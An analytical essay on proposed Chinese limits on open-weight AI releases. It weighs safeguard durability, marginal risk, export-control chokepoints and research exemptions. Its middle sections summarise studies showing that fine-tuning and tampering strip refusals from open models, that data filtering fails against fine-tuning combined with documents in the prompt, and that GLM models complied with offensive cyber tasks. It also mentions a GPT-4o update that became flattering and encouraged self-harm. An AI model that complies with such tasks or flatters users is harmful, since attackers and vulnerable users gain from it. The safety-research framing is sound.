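Some attackers don't need to remove a model's safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI did get refusals from the same model when it made openly malicious requests, so the wording of the tasks probably matters.

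The second premise would be false if developers could build safeguards that attackers couldn't easily undo. Researchers have tried making refusals harder to remove and keeping the model from learning dangerous knowledge.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering. They ran each attack on each model 40 times with different settings, as a patient attacker would, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. On a scale from 0 for a harmless answer to 1 for full and convincing compliance, every model, including the five hardened ones, scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it.

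One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the hardened model got only about 18 percent of the general test right, compared with about 45 percent for the original, so few people would want to use it. Some defences worked against a much weaker attack. Booster, for example, cut the harmfulness score of a small Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. But an attacker who has the weights has no reason to use the weaker attack. In smaller trials, models of 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with.

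O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, took the second approach and filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data. Their filter has two stages:

1. A simple program looks for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and accepts any document with fewer than two of them. More than 90 percent of documents pass at this point.
2. A small language model reads the rest and rejects those that resemble examples experts had labelled as dangerous.

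The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used in training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and threw out every document with two or more blocked terms.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the filter, and tested them on harmless questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They also resisted fine-tuning well through 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

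Even so, that much fine-tuning is cheap. It takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations by the usual estimate, which one chip could finish in about nine hours for 17 dollars at the speed and rental price assumed earlier. The main obstacle for an attacker is finding the right text, and *Open Technical Problems* says it is unclear how large an obstacle that is.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information in its prompt, such as a scientific paper. O'Brien and colleagues partly fixed this with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on dangerous subjects. But none of their defences stopped an attacker who combined fine-tuning with documents in the prompt.

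Results elsewhere are mixed. *Open Technical Problems* cites a test in which filtering did not work for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and concludes that filtering seems to work for whole scientific fields but not for simple tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. The largest comparison of 2026, by Hossain and colleagues, did not test filtered models, although filtering is the most promising method. Filtering might eventually weaken the second premise for biological weapons, but the premise holds for cyberattacks.

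### Whom a national limit would stop

The third premise is almost certainly true. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and likely to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For a Chinese limit on downloads, the obvious chokepoint is just before publication.

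A download limit aimed only at foreigners would be impractical, because anyone in China who could download a model could repost it for the whole world. An effective limit would therefore have to end open release inside China as well, and Chinese safety researchers would lose access to the weights along with everyone else.

Dangerous users could keep using GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are already good enough for serious attacks, or wait for an American open model to catch up, which would take about three months if cyber skills follow the general pattern. Chinese state hackers would presumably have access anyway, and hackers working for other capable states might steal the weights. A limit would mostly affect criminals who depend on free downloads, and only until another country released something as good.

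An extra three months may still be worth having, because it would lengthen the defenders' head start from six or seven months to nine or ten. But the benefit would disappear if American companies began releasing models as strong as the Chinese ones, so a national limit works much better if other countries adopt it too.

### Marginal risk and marginal benefit

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with closed models or older technology. Suppose 100 criminal groups can carry out a certain attack today, and a new open Chinese model would raise the number to 130. The marginal risk comes from the extra 30 groups. If a similar American model is due a month later, the Chinese release only gives those 30 groups the ability a month earlier.

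*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of the test. For GLM-5.3 and the Firefox attacks, they might look like this:

1. **Specify the threat.** A criminal uses a published fix to attack people whose browsers don't have it yet.
2. **Assess the existing risk.** Skilled hackers could already do this by hand.
3. **Assess the existing defences.** Browsers update themselves, but only after the repaired version ships.
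4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The model built working attacks on six releases for about 1,000 dollars each.
5. **Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against.** Mozilla could ship fixes faster, which would help against human attackers too.
6. **State the uncertainty.** Nobody knows how many criminals have the money and the motive but lacked the skill.

On this analysis, GLM-5.3 added a real risk when its weights were released in August, but a second model with the same skill would add very little today. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that existing research was insufficient to measure the marginal risk of open models. Tests like Epoch AI's have since made the fourth step much easier, at least for cyberattacks, but the sixth step is still guesswork.

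Research benefits should also be judged by what a new open model adds to those already available. It adds little to general interpretability research if five similar models exist. A model well ahead of the others adds much more, but it is also more useful to criminals. Because the benefits to both groups tend to rise together, a government can't expect to find many models that are very valuable to researchers and of no use to attackers.

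Some of the research benefit also depends on the release itself. Finding out how cheaply someone can remove GLM-5.3's refusals is important mainly because Zhipu published the weights. Research on a model's hidden behaviour is useful even when the weights are private, because that behaviour also poses a risk to people who use the model through an API.

### What the different sides want

The Chinese commerce ministry says its draft is meant to prevent AI from getting out of control or spreading improperly, while protecting normal exchange. It also says that other major economies have export controls and that most Chinese AI technology will remain freely exportable, according to CCTV News. The proposed ban on tools that generate malicious code fits the safety case well, but the rules for large models fit it less well, because a developer could get an automatic licence to publish even the most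 dangerous model if no banned technology was involved.

Beijing may still be undecided about whether to restrict open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Beijing could have blocked the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and evidently found the risk acceptable. Open models bring China prestige and potential cloud customers, and put pressure on American companies' prices. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the policy, given how closely the state monitors its internet, but thinks that cyber threats to China itself might. Mark Witzke, a scholar of US-China technology policy quoted by Shen (2026), similarly suggests that China may come to find such models too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

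The semi-official account Yuyuan Tantian argues that open weights let more people test models. It presents this as a reply to the United States, which it says views AI as safe only in a few hands. Outside tests of Chinese models support Yuyuan Tantian's argument. But finding a flaw in a downloadable model doesn't fix the copies that attackers already have, so more testing only partly answers the misuse argument.

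American officials worry about the spread of Chinese models for a different reason. The commerce secretary and the House committees mostly fear that Americans will come to depend on models with hidden flaws. Banning those models from federal systems would address that fear, but it would not stop a hacker from downloading them. The US government has been more relaxed about open weights in general. In July 2024, a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting them and recommended monitoring the risks instead. It might reach a different conclusion now that open models can build browser exploits.

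Defenders of open release cite benefits beyond safety research. Kapoor and colleagues also credit open models with increasing innovation and competition, and with spreading decisions about AI among more people. UK AISI, which warns about the irreversible risk of misuse, says that some of its safety work needs open weights.

### Four kinds of exemption

A government that restricts large models can still make exceptions for research. The table compares four ways to do so.

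| Exemption | Who decides | How fast | What researchers can do | How the weights might leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic licence for open release | The developer, after applying to the ministry | Days | Anything their hardware allows | They are already public |
| Licence for vetted researchers | The ministry and the developer | Months | Nearly anything, within the contract | Through any licensee |
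| Delayed release | The developer or the ministry | As long as the delay | API tests first, anything later | Through theft from the developer during the delay |
| Secure facility | The host | Weeks or months | Experiments the host approves | Through a break-in or slow copying of results |

Vetting has a poor record of preventing leaks. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. If 50 licensees each had a 1 percent chance of leaking a model each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 39 percent. The developer could put a different hidden mark in each copy to trace leaks, which might make licensees more careful. But *Open Technical Problems* reports that researchers still struggle to make such marks both hard to notice and hard to remove.

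Short delays are already common, as with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Abdullahi, in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, saw Zhipu's two-week delay as a sign of the tension between open access and preventing misuse. Testers easily got past GLM-5.3's safeguards afterwards, so the delay was evidently too short to produce strong refusals, and fine-tuning would have removed them anyway. A delay is more useful for warning defenders and for deciding whether to publish at all.

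A developer could also publish most of a model's layers and run the rest on its own servers, but users might be able to reconstruct the missing ones. It could instead publish the weights in an encrypted form that still allows computation. Current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 is tens of thousands of times larger.

### A Brazilian group and a model with 3 trillion parameters

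Suppose a university group in Brazil suspects that a new Chinese model with 3 trillion parameters refuses harmful requests less often in Portuguese than in Chinese or English. The group wants to measure the difference, find the cause in the model's activations, and see whether fine-tuning can fix it.

Under an automatic licence, the Chinese developer does the paperwork and the group downloads the model on the same day as everyone else, including criminals. At 4 bits per weight, the model fills 1.5 terabytes, slightly too much for one server with eight B200 chips, so the group would have to rent two. At an assumed 4 dollars per chip per hour, 200 hours on both servers would cost 12,800 dollars. Those 200 hours are enough for probes and steering, and perhaps for a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The group can do the whole study if it can find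 the money.

Under a licence for vetted researchers, the group would first have to persuade the developer to apply on its behalf. China's existing rules for restricted technology give officials 30 working days to decide on an application and another 15 to check the signed contract, so approval could take nine weeks on top of the negotiations. The process might be easier if Brazil belongs to the World AI Cooperation Organization. The contract would probably require the group to keep the weights on hardware it owns rather than on rented servers. A well-funded institute in São Paulo might manage that, but a small department elsewhere in Brazil almost certainly couldn't.

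If the developer delays the weights by six months, the group can start by measuring refusals in Portuguese through the API. It has to wait for the weights to do the rest of its work, and by then the model may be out of date. Moonshot, for example, launched K3.1 Pro only about three months after K3. A two-week delay would hardly matter, because the group's grant application would take longer than that.

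A secure facility might suit this group well, because the host would supply the chips. If the facility allowed remote access, the group could run its probes from Brazil and receive only the scores. However, the group would need permission to fine-tune, and the host would see every prompt. A Chinese host would have little reason to object to a study of Portuguese refusals, though it might object if the group added questions about Tiananmen. A university outside China could run the facility instead, but only if the ministry let the weights leave the country.
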